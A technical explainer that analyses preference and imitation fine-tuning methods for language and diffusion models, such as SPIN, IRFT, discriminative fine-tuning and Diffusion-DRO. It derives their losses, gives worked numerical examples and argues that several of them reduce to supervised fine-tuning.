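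Implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT) removes the reward model from RFT, as DPO does from RLHF, and applies the gradient directly to the policy parameters $\theta$. In each round it draws one sample per prompt, then takes many gradient steps before sampling again. The implementation also applies a logistic function to the margin, as DPO does, so that the push to increase the margin weakens as the margin grows.

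Li and colleagues also tested the methods on held-out comparison pairs from the Anthropic dataset. None of the methods had trained on rejected outputs. SFT gave the rejected outputs a higher log probability than the preferred ones, while RFT and IRFT favoured the preferred ones. This looks like good evidence for the contrast between demonstrations and samples, but the gradient above does not explain the result.

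### Fresh samples cancel out

The second half of the gradient is zero. For any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\phi(y)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\phi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_\phi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\phi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

If the samples come from the current policy, lowering their log probability contributes nothing to the gradient on average, which leaves the gradient of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It does add noise, and generating the samples takes compute.

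A small case shows the cancellation. Suppose that a policy has three possible answers and gives them 20%, 30% and 50% probability. It holds a raw score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, as a language model does for each token. Lowering the log probability of one answer lowers its score and raises the other two:

| Sampled answer | How often | Change to score 1 | Change to score 2 | Change to score 3 |
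|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −0.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 30% | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 50% | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy samples answer 3 most often, but each of those samples pushes on the answer less strongly, and the other samples push it back up.

SFT already contrasts the demonstration with the policy's own samples, which IRL seems to add. If answer 3 is the demonstration, an SFT step changes the three scores by −0.2, −0.3 and +0.5. It lowers each wrong answer's score in proportion to how often the policy gives that answer, just as sampling from the policy and lowering the samples' scores would. Ziebart and colleagues' gradient has to subtract the samples explicitly because their reward is a raw score. A log probability is already normalised, so subtracting the samples again has no effect.

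The outer objective of the bilevel problem is also identical to SFT's, and the only added condition is that the policy must be optimal for some reward. If the reward can be any function, this condition excludes almost no policies, because every policy $\pi$ that uses only outputs the reference model can produce is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Apart from sampling noise, any difference from SFT must therefore come from out-of-date samples, the logistic function around the margin, or a limit on the reward.

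**Out-of-date samples.** IRFT reuses its samples for many steps, and by then they come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Their average gradient is no longer zero. Subtracting it pushes the current policy away from the old one. In terms of the raw scores, the demonstrations contribute $\pi_E-\pi$ and the old samples $\pi_{\text{old}}-\pi$, so the difference is

$$\pi_E-\pi_{\text{old}}.$$

The update no longer depends on the current policy. If the expert gives the three answers 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and the old policy is the one in the table, SFT stops when the policy matches the expert's percentages. The plain margin with old samples keeps changing the scores by −0.1, 0 and +0.1 at every step, so answer 3 ends up with nearly all the probability. Samples from the current policy would prevent this, but they would also make the method SFT again.

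Li and colleagues treat the use of old samples as a bias in the gradient and prove that training still converges given enough rounds of sampling. But with a plain margin and an unrestricted reward, that bias is the only difference between their method and SFT.

With the logistic function, the weight of a pair depends on its margin, as in DPO. Even if the samples are fresh, training pushes some down harder than others, so the pushes need not cancel.

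**A limit on the reward.** Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage of IRL with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is answer 3. SFT, trained to its optimum, puts a probability of 1 on answer 3. For IRL, they assume that the reward lies between 0 and $R$. The best reward gives $R$ to answer 3 and 0 to the others, so

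$$\pi_{\text{IRL}}(\text{answer 3})=\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{e^{R/\beta}+2}.$$

With $R/\beta=2$, this is about 0.79, and the other two answers keep about 0.11 each. Li and colleagues see this as a benefit of the IRL formulation, since a pretrained model presumably contains useful information about answers that the dataset happens to lack. But the difference comes from the bound on the reward. With $R/\beta=5$ the probability is 0.987, and with no bound it rises to 1, as in SFT. A reward between 0 and $R$ can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most $e^{R/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 when $R/\beta=2$. Maximum likelihood with the same cap on the odds would also give 0.79, without using a reward.

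The bound may still be useful. A separate reward network, as in RFT, imposes its own limit because it cannot represent every function of the prompt and the output, and researchers have offered other reasons why training on a model's own samples could beat SFT. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reaches a similar view of SFT starting from DPO. It presents SFT as a special case of implicit reward learning without the KL term, and reports that a lower learning rate improved SFT considerably. A lower learning rate tends to keep the policy closer to its starting point, so it may partly replace the missing penalty.

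### SPIN and DPO have the same loss

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, arrived at almost the same algorithm as IRFT by thinking about games. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a model competes against its own previous version. The old model $\pi_t$ answers every prompt in the demonstration dataset, and the new model learns to tell the demonstrations from those answers. The new model then becomes the old model for the next round.

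With $\rho_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)$, the loss in their experiments is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{y_E\sim\pi_E,\;y\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_E)}{\rho_\theta(y)}\right)\right].$$

SPIN uses the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred output, the old model's sample as the rejected one, and the old model as the reference. Li and colleagues point out that IRFT with a single round of sampling is the same procedure. SPIN-Diffusion later applied the method to image models.

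One of Chen and colleagues' prompts is about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about having no current data and gives buses as the traditional favourite. The starting model made up precise shares, with 55% of commuters driving and 23% on public transport. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer also included such a disclaimer and described the options without percentages.

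The loss amounts to a guessing game. Suppose that someone has an expert's answer and the old model's answer to the same prompt, and must say which is which. If the expert's distribution were $\pi_\theta$, the probability of $y_E$ being the expert's would be

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_E)\,\pi_t(y)}{\pi_\theta(y_E)\,\pi_t(y)+\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_t(y_E)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_E)}{\rho_\theta(y)}\right).$$

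With $\beta=1$, SPIN minimises the log loss of this guess, which is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ equals the expert's distribution. Finn and colleagues used the same technique when they built the policy's probability into the discriminator. So with $\beta=1$, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, one round of SPIN reaches the same distribution as SFT.

For other values of $\beta$, Chen and colleagues prove that a round ends at

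$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the expert gives the first one 50% of the time while the old model gives it 20% of the time. The new model gives the first answer 50% of the time with $\beta=1$, about 33% with $\beta=2$, and more than 99.99% with $\beta=0.1$, a common setting for DPO.

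If the old model already matches the expert, the ratio is 1 for every output and training does not change the model. Chen and colleagues prove that the data distribution is a fixed point for any decreasing convex loss that satisfies mild conditions, including the hinge loss. They also acknowledge that this caps SPIN's performance at the level of its demonstrations.

Training does not necessarily converge to the fixed point. Taking logarithms of the update shows that each round multiplies the log ratio between model and expert by $1-1/\beta$, apart from a constant for each prompt. With $\beta=2$, the log ratio halves every round. With $\beta=0.1$, it changes sign and grows ninefold, so repeated exact minimisation would move the model further from the expert each round. Small values may work in practice because a few passes over a finite dataset presumably stop well short of the exact minimum.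 Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\beta$ as the model approaches the data.

The first step of each SPIN round is even closer to SFT. The new and old models are identical then, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Because the samples come from the current model, their gradient terms average to zero, and the expected step is an SFT step scaled by $\beta/2$. SPIN departs from SFT only in later steps of the round.

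SPIN and DPO differ mainly in the source of their pairs. In DPO, a person or a model has judged which of two outputs is better. In SPIN, the label records only where each output came from, so a generated sample is labelled worse even when it is the better answer. This matters more as the model improves. Chen and colleagues call the two methods fundamentally different because SPIN needs no preference labels, runs in rounds by design, and works with losses other than the logistic one. But developers also run DPO in rounds with new pairs, and the SPIN experiments used the logistic loss.

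Zeng and colleagues derive SPIN from maximum-likelihood IRL by writing the reward as a log ratio of policies and then dropping the requirement that the policy be optimal for a reward. The same step leads from RLHF to DPO, and they show by example that it can allow policies that RLHF rules out. Suppose that a reference model gives each of two answers 50% of the time and never gives a third, and that the only preference pair ranks answer 1 above answer 2. Any policy that never gives answer 2 and sometimes gives answer 1 minimises the DPO loss, even if it nearly always gives answer 3. RLHF keeps the probability of answer 3 at zero. SPIN allows the same freedom as DPO because its loss depends only on the ratio between demonstration and sample, whereas the SFT loss rises whenever a demonstration loses probability.

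### What SPIN and IRFT gained in 2024

Both teams started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after SFT on 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a dataset written by OpenAI's models. They trained it further on 50,000 of the same prompts. The score is the average over the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of the time that covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics.

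In Li and colleagues' runs, the starting model scored 59.48. SPIN took it to 61.02 and the best version of IRFT to 61.03. Their results also show what happens when the samples are fresher:

| Rounds of sampling per two passes over the data | Score after two passes | Score after four passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SPIN) | 60.32 | 61.02 |
| 5 (IRFT) | 60.71 | 61.03 |
| 8 (IRFT) | 59.85 | 60.25 |

Sampling more often does not reliably help, and the runs with the freshest samples gained the least. Li and colleagues attribute this to the extra variance of frequent sampling and suggest about five rounds. The cancellation would also lead us to expect roughly this result, but a half-point difference between single runs is weak evidence. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the starting model and SFT both scored 37.27, and all the SPIN and IRFT runs scored between 37.18 and 37.69.

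Chen and colleagues reported larger gains for SPIN in their own evaluation, where the average score rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and later rounds progressively less. Two more passes of plain SFT over the full dataset added under one point. They also compared SPIN with a version of the same model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. SPIN matched that model's average after one round and passed it after two.

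Later teams got worse results from repeated rounds of SPIN. Zeng and colleagues tested a closely related model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions scored out of 10. SPIN raised the score from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round, but the score fell to 3.29 in the second. IRL with an explicit reward model raised the score to 6.33 and then to 6.60. Chen and colleagues had mixed each round's samples with those from the previous round, which probably steadied their training.

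### Discriminative fine-tuning

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, avoid pairs altogether. Their method, discriminative fine-tuning (DFT), compares the demonstration with all possible outputs at once, by minimising

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_E\mid x)+\tau\log\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/\tau}.$$

The first part is the SFT loss, and the second penalises outputs to which the policy assigns high probability. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the penalty concentrates on the most likely outputs. When $\tau=1$, the sum is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so DFT reduces to SFT.

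For other temperatures, the gradient still raises the log probability of the demonstration and lowers that of a sample, but the sample comes from a distribution proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1/\tau}$, so the cancellation fails. For $\tau<1$, this distribution is a sharper version of the policy. With enough data, the sharpened policy matches the expert, which leaves the policy itself flatter than the expert. If the expert splits 90% to 10% between two answers and $\tau=0.5$, the best policy splits 75% to 25%. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the penalty becomes the log probability of the most likely output, and the loss vanishes once that output is the demonstration. This is close to max-margin IRL, where the expert's output must score higher than the best alternative.

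The sum over all possible outputs is too large to compute, so Guo and colleagues estimate it from a few samples of the starting model, reweighted by their probabilities. To get bad answers, they prefix the prompt with an instruction such as "You are an unhelpful assistant". They generate all the samples before training begins. DFT2, a version that needs fewer computing resources, averages log probabilities over the length of the output and leaves out the reweighting.

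They trained Mistral-7B directly from its pretrained state, using the better answer from each of about 61,000 preference pairs as the demonstration, and averaged seven tests:

| Method | Average of seven tests | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.79 | 49.72 |
| SPIN | 57.80 | 23.11 |
| DFT | 62.84 | 51.20 |
| DFT2 | 62.56 | 51.20 |

SPIN's deficit comes almost entirely from the instruction-following test. On the other six tests, it averages 63.6 against 63.8 for SFT. Guo and colleagues attribute SPIN's better results in Chen and colleagues' earlier work to its starting point there, a model that had already gone through SFT. Yet when Guo and colleagues ran SFT first and then DPO on the same generated samples, the average was still only 58.57, with 26.43 on instruction following. They also found that the log probability of the demonstrations fell during training with SimPO,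 another pairwise loss. With DFT, which keeps the SFT loss as part of its objective, the log probability stayed close to its course under SFT.

DFT scored about one point higher than SFT. SFT followed by DPO on the real preference pairs scored 62.98, barely above DFT, but beat DFT on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares whole answers.

### Later self-play variants

Several teams have tried to make SPIN more stable. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that the loss stops guiding the model once its samples are as good as the demonstrations. If the two outputs in a pair are identical, the margin is zero for every policy, so the pair provides no training signal. If only the distributions match, the plain margin still averages zero for every policy, but the logistic loss does provide a signal. Because any two outputs appear equally often in either order, the average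 logistic loss is lowest at a margin of zero, which keeps the model in place. With finite data this effect is weak, so training may drift anyway.

Their other objection is better supported. SPIN rewards an output for gaining probability relative to the old model, but a model generates outputs according to their absolute probability. In nearly half of the training examples in their runs, the demonstration had a higher implicit reward than the generated sample but a lower log probability.

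T-SPIN drops the reference model, so the reward is the log probability. It also adds a third output to each pair, a sample from the model before the first round. Training ranks the demonstration above the current sample and the current sample above the original one. On ten tests, the starting model averaged 38.56. SPIN peaked at 41.14 in its third round and then declined, while T-SPIN kept rising to 43.47. SFT reached 42.01 with four times as many demonstrations. Nearly nine-tenths of T-SPIN's gain came from two tests, instruction following and school mathematics. Without the original samples, T-SPIN's final average was 41.79.

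*SPACE* (2025) sets the rewards of demonstrations and generated samples independently, rather than using the gap between them. It does this with noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by distinguishing real data from artificial data. In theory, the model converges to the data distribution and stays there.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, trace the instability to the missing bound on the reward. They show that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation in which the implicit reward can grow arbitrarily large. For the logistic loss, the ideal reward is the log ratio of the expert's probability to the old model's. An output with a probability of 1% under the expert and 0.0001% under the old model should therefore have a reward of about 9.2, and a rarer one would have more. Their alternative, self-play imitation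 fine-tuning (SPIF), uses squared errors to pull the reward of demonstrations towards a fixed number $1/c$ and that of generated samples towards $-1/c$. The ideal reward is then

$$r(y)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\pi_E(y)-\pi_t(y)}{\pi_E(y)+\pi_t(y)},$$

which never leaves the range between those two numbers. The output in the example gets almost exactly $1/c$.

They trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat dialogues with five random seeds each. The table averages their four tests of common sense and general knowledge, with three rounds for each self-play method.

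| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIN finishes within 0.2 points of SFT on all three models, but it requires generating 150,000 samples that SFT doesn't need. SPIF beats SFT by 0.7 to 1.8 points. As well as using the bound, SPIF penalises changes in the reward from one round to the next, so the bound may not explain all of the improvement.

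## How does the max-margin form work for an image diffusion model?

SFT, DPO and SPIN all use the probability that a language model gives to a complete output. An image diffusion model cannot practically compute this probability. In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) avoid computing it by applying max-margin IRL to the whole denoising process. Their method, diffusion denoising ranking optimisation (Diffusion-DRO), learns only from good images, and its loss consists only of noise-prediction errors.

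### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made popular, each training step takes a real image $y_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random from 1 to $T$, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$y_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,y_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon.$$

The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first level to almost 0 at the last, which was level 1,000 in their experiments. At $a_t=0.25$, for example, each pixel keeps half its value and gains 0.87 times a random number. The network sees the noisy image, the level and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt $x$, and it predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error

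$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t)\|^2\big],$$

where $\epsilon_\theta(y_t)$ is short for the prediction given $y_t$, $t$ and $x$.

To make an image, the sampler starts from pure noise $y_T$ and works down through the noise levels. At each level it subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise, so each step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, $\pi_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)$, whose mean depends on the network's prediction.

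The squared error also has a probabilistic meaning. During training the clean image is known, so the correct Gaussian for the step from $y_t$ back to $y_{t-1}$ can be calculated. If the model's Gaussian has the same spread, the KL divergence between the two is proportional to the squared distance between their means, and so to the squared error in the noise. Adding the squared errors over all levels, with a weight for each level, gives an upper bound on the negative log probability of the image, up to a constant. Ho and colleagues found that dropping the weights made the bound slightly worse but the pictures much better. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, a standard measure of distance from real images fell from 13.51 to 3.17. Wu and colleagues also drop the weights.

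### Why the probability of a finished image is intractable

A language model writes a given sequence of tokens in only one way, so its probability is a single product. A diffusion model can arrive at the same image through endlessly many sequences of noisy images, and the probability of the image adds up all of them:

$$\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)=\int \pi_\theta(y_{0:T}\mid x)\;dy_{1:T}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so with 1,000 noise levels this is an integral over about three million variables. Another formula applies to samplers that add no fresh noise, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as computationally intensive, and differentiating through a full sampling run can make gradients vanish or explode.

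One complete path from noise to image is much easier to handle. Its probability is a product over steps, as for text. The reference model and the fine-tuned model start from the same distribution of pure noise, so that factor cancels in their ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{0:T}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{0:T}\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)}.$$

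### From a path reward to a single model

Wu and colleagues therefore give the reward to the path. They assume a reward $R(x,y_{0:T})$ whose average, over the paths that end in a given image, equals the reward of that image. They also charge the KL penalty on paths:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y_{0:T}\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y_{0:T})\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y_{0:T}\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{0:T}\mid x)\big).$$

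The path penalty is at least as large as the penalty on images, because it also charges the policy for reaching the same image by different routes. The new objective is thus a lower bound on the old one. Its solution has the usual form, now over paths:

$$\pi^*(y_{0:T}\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{0:T}\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y_{0:T})/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The reward itself has to come from the demonstrations. The max-margin condition is that expert images outscore generated ones on average:

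$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[R(x,y_{0:T})\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y_{0:T})\big].$$

A constant reward meets this condition, so training maximises the difference between the two sides. Abbeel and Ng's loop compared the expert with every earlier policy, whereas Diffusion-DRO compares it only with the current policy.

Followed literally, this would mean alternating between fitting a reward and running reinforcement learning against it. Wu and colleagues avoid the second half by writing the reward as a log ratio, as DPO does, with a second diffusion model $\pi_\phi$ inside it:

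$$R_\phi(x,y_{0:T})=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{0:T}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{0:T}\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{Z}\exp\left(\log\frac{\pi_\phi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log Z\right)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{Z}\cdot\frac{\pi_\phi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\cdot Z=\pi_\phi.$$

The best policy for this reward is $\pi_\phi$, the model inside the reward. After fitting the reward, the developer only has to copy the weights of $\pi_\phi$ into $\pi_\theta$, so a single optimisation replaces the alternation.

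The same fact made maximum-likelihood IRL very close to SFT, so we should expect Diffusion-DRO to be close to SFT too, and its loss shows that it is.

### The loss in terms of noise prediction

The margin is the average path reward of the demonstrations minus that of the generated samples. Both terms contain the log ratio of $\pi_\phi$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and turn into squared errors, but against different targets.

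A demonstration arrives as a finished image, with no denoising path attached. Wu and colleagues make one up by adding noise to the image, exactly as in ordinary training. The noise $\epsilon$ is then known, and the KL calculation above gives, for each level,

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y^E_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(y^E_t)\|^2,$$

where $y^E_t$ is the noisy demonstration. This is positive if the trained model predicts the noise better than the reference model does.

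For a generated sample, $y_t$ comes from the policy's own sampler, partway through making an image. Nobody added noise to a clean picture, so there is no true answer to compare with. The correct distribution for the next step is by definition the policy's own, and the target becomes the policy's prediction $\epsilon_\theta(y_t)$:

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(y_t)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon_\theta(y_t)-\epsilon_\phi(y_t)\|^2.$$

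The margin $\Delta_\phi$ is the first expression minus the second. To maximise it, training minimises $-\Delta_\phi$, and the terms without $\phi$ have no influence on the gradient. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mm}}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(y^E_t)\|^2}_{\text{SFT}}\;-\;\underbrace{\|\epsilon_\theta(y_t)-\epsilon_\phi(y_t)\|^2}_{\text{push away from the policy}}\Big].$$

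The first term is the standard diffusion loss on the demonstrations, which is the SFT loss for a diffusion model. The second term rewards the trained model for predicting differently from the current policy on the policy's own partly denoised images.

The penalty strength $\beta$ multiplies the whole margin, so it only affects the step size. The reference model no longer appears in the gradient. Although the derivation began with a KL penalty, this loss therefore does not pull the model back towards its starting point.

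### Why the loss needs a threshold

Right after the developer copies $\pi_\phi$ into $\pi_\theta$, the two models make identical predictions, so the second term is zero. Its gradient is also zero, because a squared distance is flat at its minimum. The next update is therefore a pure SFT update.

Fresh samples also had no effect in maximum-likelihood IRL for language models, but their gradients cancelled only on average. For the diffusion model, each sample's gradient is exactly zero because Wu and colleagues calculate the average over the next denoising step with a formula instead of estimating it from random draws.

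If the developer waits before copying again, the models drift apart and the second term starts to push. Nothing limits it. Suppose that for some noisy input the right prediction is a single number, 1.0, that the policy predicts 0.8, and that demonstrations and generated samples both pass through this input. With $p$ for the trained model's prediction, the loss is

$$(1-p)^2-(0.8-p)^2=0.36-0.4p.$$

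SFT would stop at $p=1$, but this loss falls from −0.04 there to −1.64 at $p=5$, and it keeps falling as $p$ rises further. This happens because the $p^2$ terms in the two squares cancel, leaving a straight line. The plain margin with old samples pushed a language model past the expert's percentages in the same way.

Copying more often reduces the problem. Wu and colleagues argue, though, that copying too often leaves the reward model little chance to learn the difference between expert and policy, while copying too rarely lets it overfit to one version of the policy. Their answer is to stop increasing a margin once it is large enough. The thresholded ranking loss is

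$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRL}}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(m,\,-\Delta_\phi)\big],$$

with a negative threshold $m$. This is the hinge loss with a required margin of $|m|$, apart from a constant, since $\max(m,-\Delta)=m+\max(0,\,|m|-\Delta)$.

For example, take one demonstration and one generated sample with these squared errors:

| | Reference model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, against the added noise | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
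| Generated sample, against the policy's prediction | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The trained model has become better at denoising the demonstration and has moved away from the policy on the generated sample. Both changes widen the margin, which is $0.08-(-0.03)=0.11$. With a threshold of $m=-0.10$, the loss is $\max(-0.10,-0.11)=-0.10$, which is a constant, so the pair gives no gradient. If the error on the demonstration had fallen only to 0.25, the margin would be 0.08, the loss would be −0.08, and the pair would still contribute its full gradient.

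### The training loop

The trained model and the policy both begin as copies of the reference model. Each update then goes as follows:

1. For each pair in the batch, draw a prompt, one of its demonstrations and a noise level $t$.
2. Add noise to the demonstration to get $y^E_t$.
3. Run the policy's sampler from pure noise down to level $t$ to get $y_t$, and record the policy's prediction there.
4. Compute the margin from the trained model's and the reference model's errors, and clip the loss at $m$ for each pair separately.
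5. Take a gradient step on $\phi$.
6. After every $M$ updates, copy $\phi$ into the policy.

Step 3 accounts for most of the extra computation. SFT evaluates the network once per demonstration, while Diffusion-DRO needs a sampling run and then five evaluations to compute the margin. Wu and colleagues use a fast sampler that takes 20 steps instead of 1,000. They run it without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Guided samples would not come from the distribution used in the derivation. They do use guidance at test time, so the samples generated in training are probably worse than the images a user would see.

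Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model, with 1,600 updates of 256 pairs each. They set $m=-0.001$ and $M=1$ in all experiments.

They do not discuss one consequence of choosing $M=1$. The policy gets a new copy of the trained model after every update, so the two models are identical whenever the algorithm computes a gradient. The term that pushes the trained model away from the policy therefore never contributes a gradient. Unless the code departs from the printed algorithm, every gradient in these experiments is an SFT gradient, and the generated samples influence training only by helping to decide which pairs the threshold removes.

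With identical models, the margin simplifies to

$$\Delta_\phi=\underbrace{\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y^E_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(y^E_t)\|^2}_{\text{improvement on the demonstration}}-\underbrace{\|\epsilon_\phi(y_t)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\|^2}_{\text{drift on the generated sample}}.$$

Training skips a demonstration once its improvement over the reference model exceeds the drift by 0.001. In the worked example, the improvement is 0.08 and the drift is 0.02, so the margin is 0.06 and training would skip the demonstration.

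On this reading, Diffusion-DRO is SFT with a stopping rule for each demonstration and noise level. Such a rule could well be useful, because Wu and colleagues usually train on 500 demonstrations, and 1,600 batches of 256 use each one about 820 times, which risks overfitting. The rule directs the remaining updates to the demonstrations on which the model has improved least. But it doesn't limit drift, because the further the model has moved from the reference on its own samples, the more it has to improve on a demonstration before training skips it. If the drift always exceeds the improvement, training skips nothing and the method is ordinary SFT.

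Diffusion-DRO scored better than SFT on most automatic measures of image quality. Wu and colleagues attribute this to using the policy's outputs as negative examples. With $M=1$, skipping demonstrations is a likelier explanation. Experiments with larger values of $M$ would show whether the push away from the policy adds anything, but they do not report any.

### Comparison with Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues developed, applies DPO to diffusion models and was the obvious method to beat. It uses preference pairs, with a preferred image $y^w$ and a rejected image $y^l$, and adds noise to both. Its margin is

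$$\Delta_\theta=\Big(\|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y^w_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(y^w_t)\|^2\Big)-\Big(\|\epsilon^l-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y^l_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon^l-\epsilon_\theta(y^l_t)\|^2\Big),$$

and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta T\omega_t\,\Delta_\theta)\big],$$

where $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level that developers usually treat as a constant. The first bracket has the same form as the demonstration part of Diffusion-DRO.

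| | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Positive example | Preferred image from a pair | Demonstration |
| Negative example | Rejected image from the pair, with noise added | Half-finished image from the policy's sampler |
| Target for predictions on the negative | The added noise | The policy's own prediction |
| Loss for a margin $\Delta$ | $-\log\sigma(\beta T\omega_t\Delta)$ | $\max(m,-\Delta)$ |
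| Role of the reference model | Affects the weight of each pair | Affects which pairs the threshold removes |

*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of Diffusion-DPO is an SFT step on the preferred image plus a reversed SFT step on the rejected one, both multiplied by $\beta T\omega_t\,\sigma(-\beta T\omega_t\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. In language models $\beta$ is often 0.1, but in Diffusion-DPO $\beta T\omega_t$ can be about 2,500. Li and colleagues blame this for large, erratic updates, which force developers to use learning rates as low as $10^{-8}$. Diffusion-DRO has no such factor, and Wu and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

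Li and colleagues also object that the sigmoid falls away too fast. Once the model separates a pair, it stops learning from that pair, although fine detail in images takes many small corrections. They replace the sigmoid with a straight line that never goes below a small floor. The table gives the three weights, leaving out the overall factor in Diffusion-DPO and using a scale of 2,500 for both DPO methods:

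| Margin | Diffusion-DPO | Linear-DPO | Diffusion-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the errors are on the same scale, all three methods stop learning from a pair at about the same point. At 2,500 the sigmoid is already close to a step function, so replacing it with a threshold changes less than one might expect from the formulas. The papers disagree about how much weight a pair should get after that point. Wu and colleagues cut the weight to zero to prevent overfitting, while Li and colleagues found that a floor of 0.01 gave better images than zero, and that a much larger floor did harm. Li and colleagues tested this on a large set of preference pairs, where overfitting is less of a danger than with 500 demonstrations.

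DPO needs the log ratio for the finished image, so Diffusion-DPO has to average over all the paths that could have led to it. Sampling such paths is impractical, because the sampler can't be made to end at a given image. The derivation in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* replaces the unknown paths with noisy versions of the image, as Diffusion-DRO does for demonstrations. It also uses Jensen's inequality twice, once to move the average over paths outside the logarithm and once to replace the sum over all steps with a single random step. The inequality is that, for a convex function such as $-\log\sigma$, the function of an average is never more than the average of the function. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on the DPO loss.

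The bound can be loose. Suppose a path has two steps, which contribute 3 and −1 to the scaled margin. The total is 2, so the DPO loss is 0.13. The one-step version doubles each contribution to make up for the missing step. This gives losses of 0.002 and 2.13, which average 1.06, and almost all of that comes from the second step.

Wu and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method does not need Jensen's inequality. This is true of the plain margin because it is linear. The two steps give −6 and 2, which average to −2, the same as for the whole path. But the claim is not quite true of the training loss, because the algorithm applies a convex threshold to each pair at a single noise level. The loss is therefore again an upper bound on the result of clipping the average margin.

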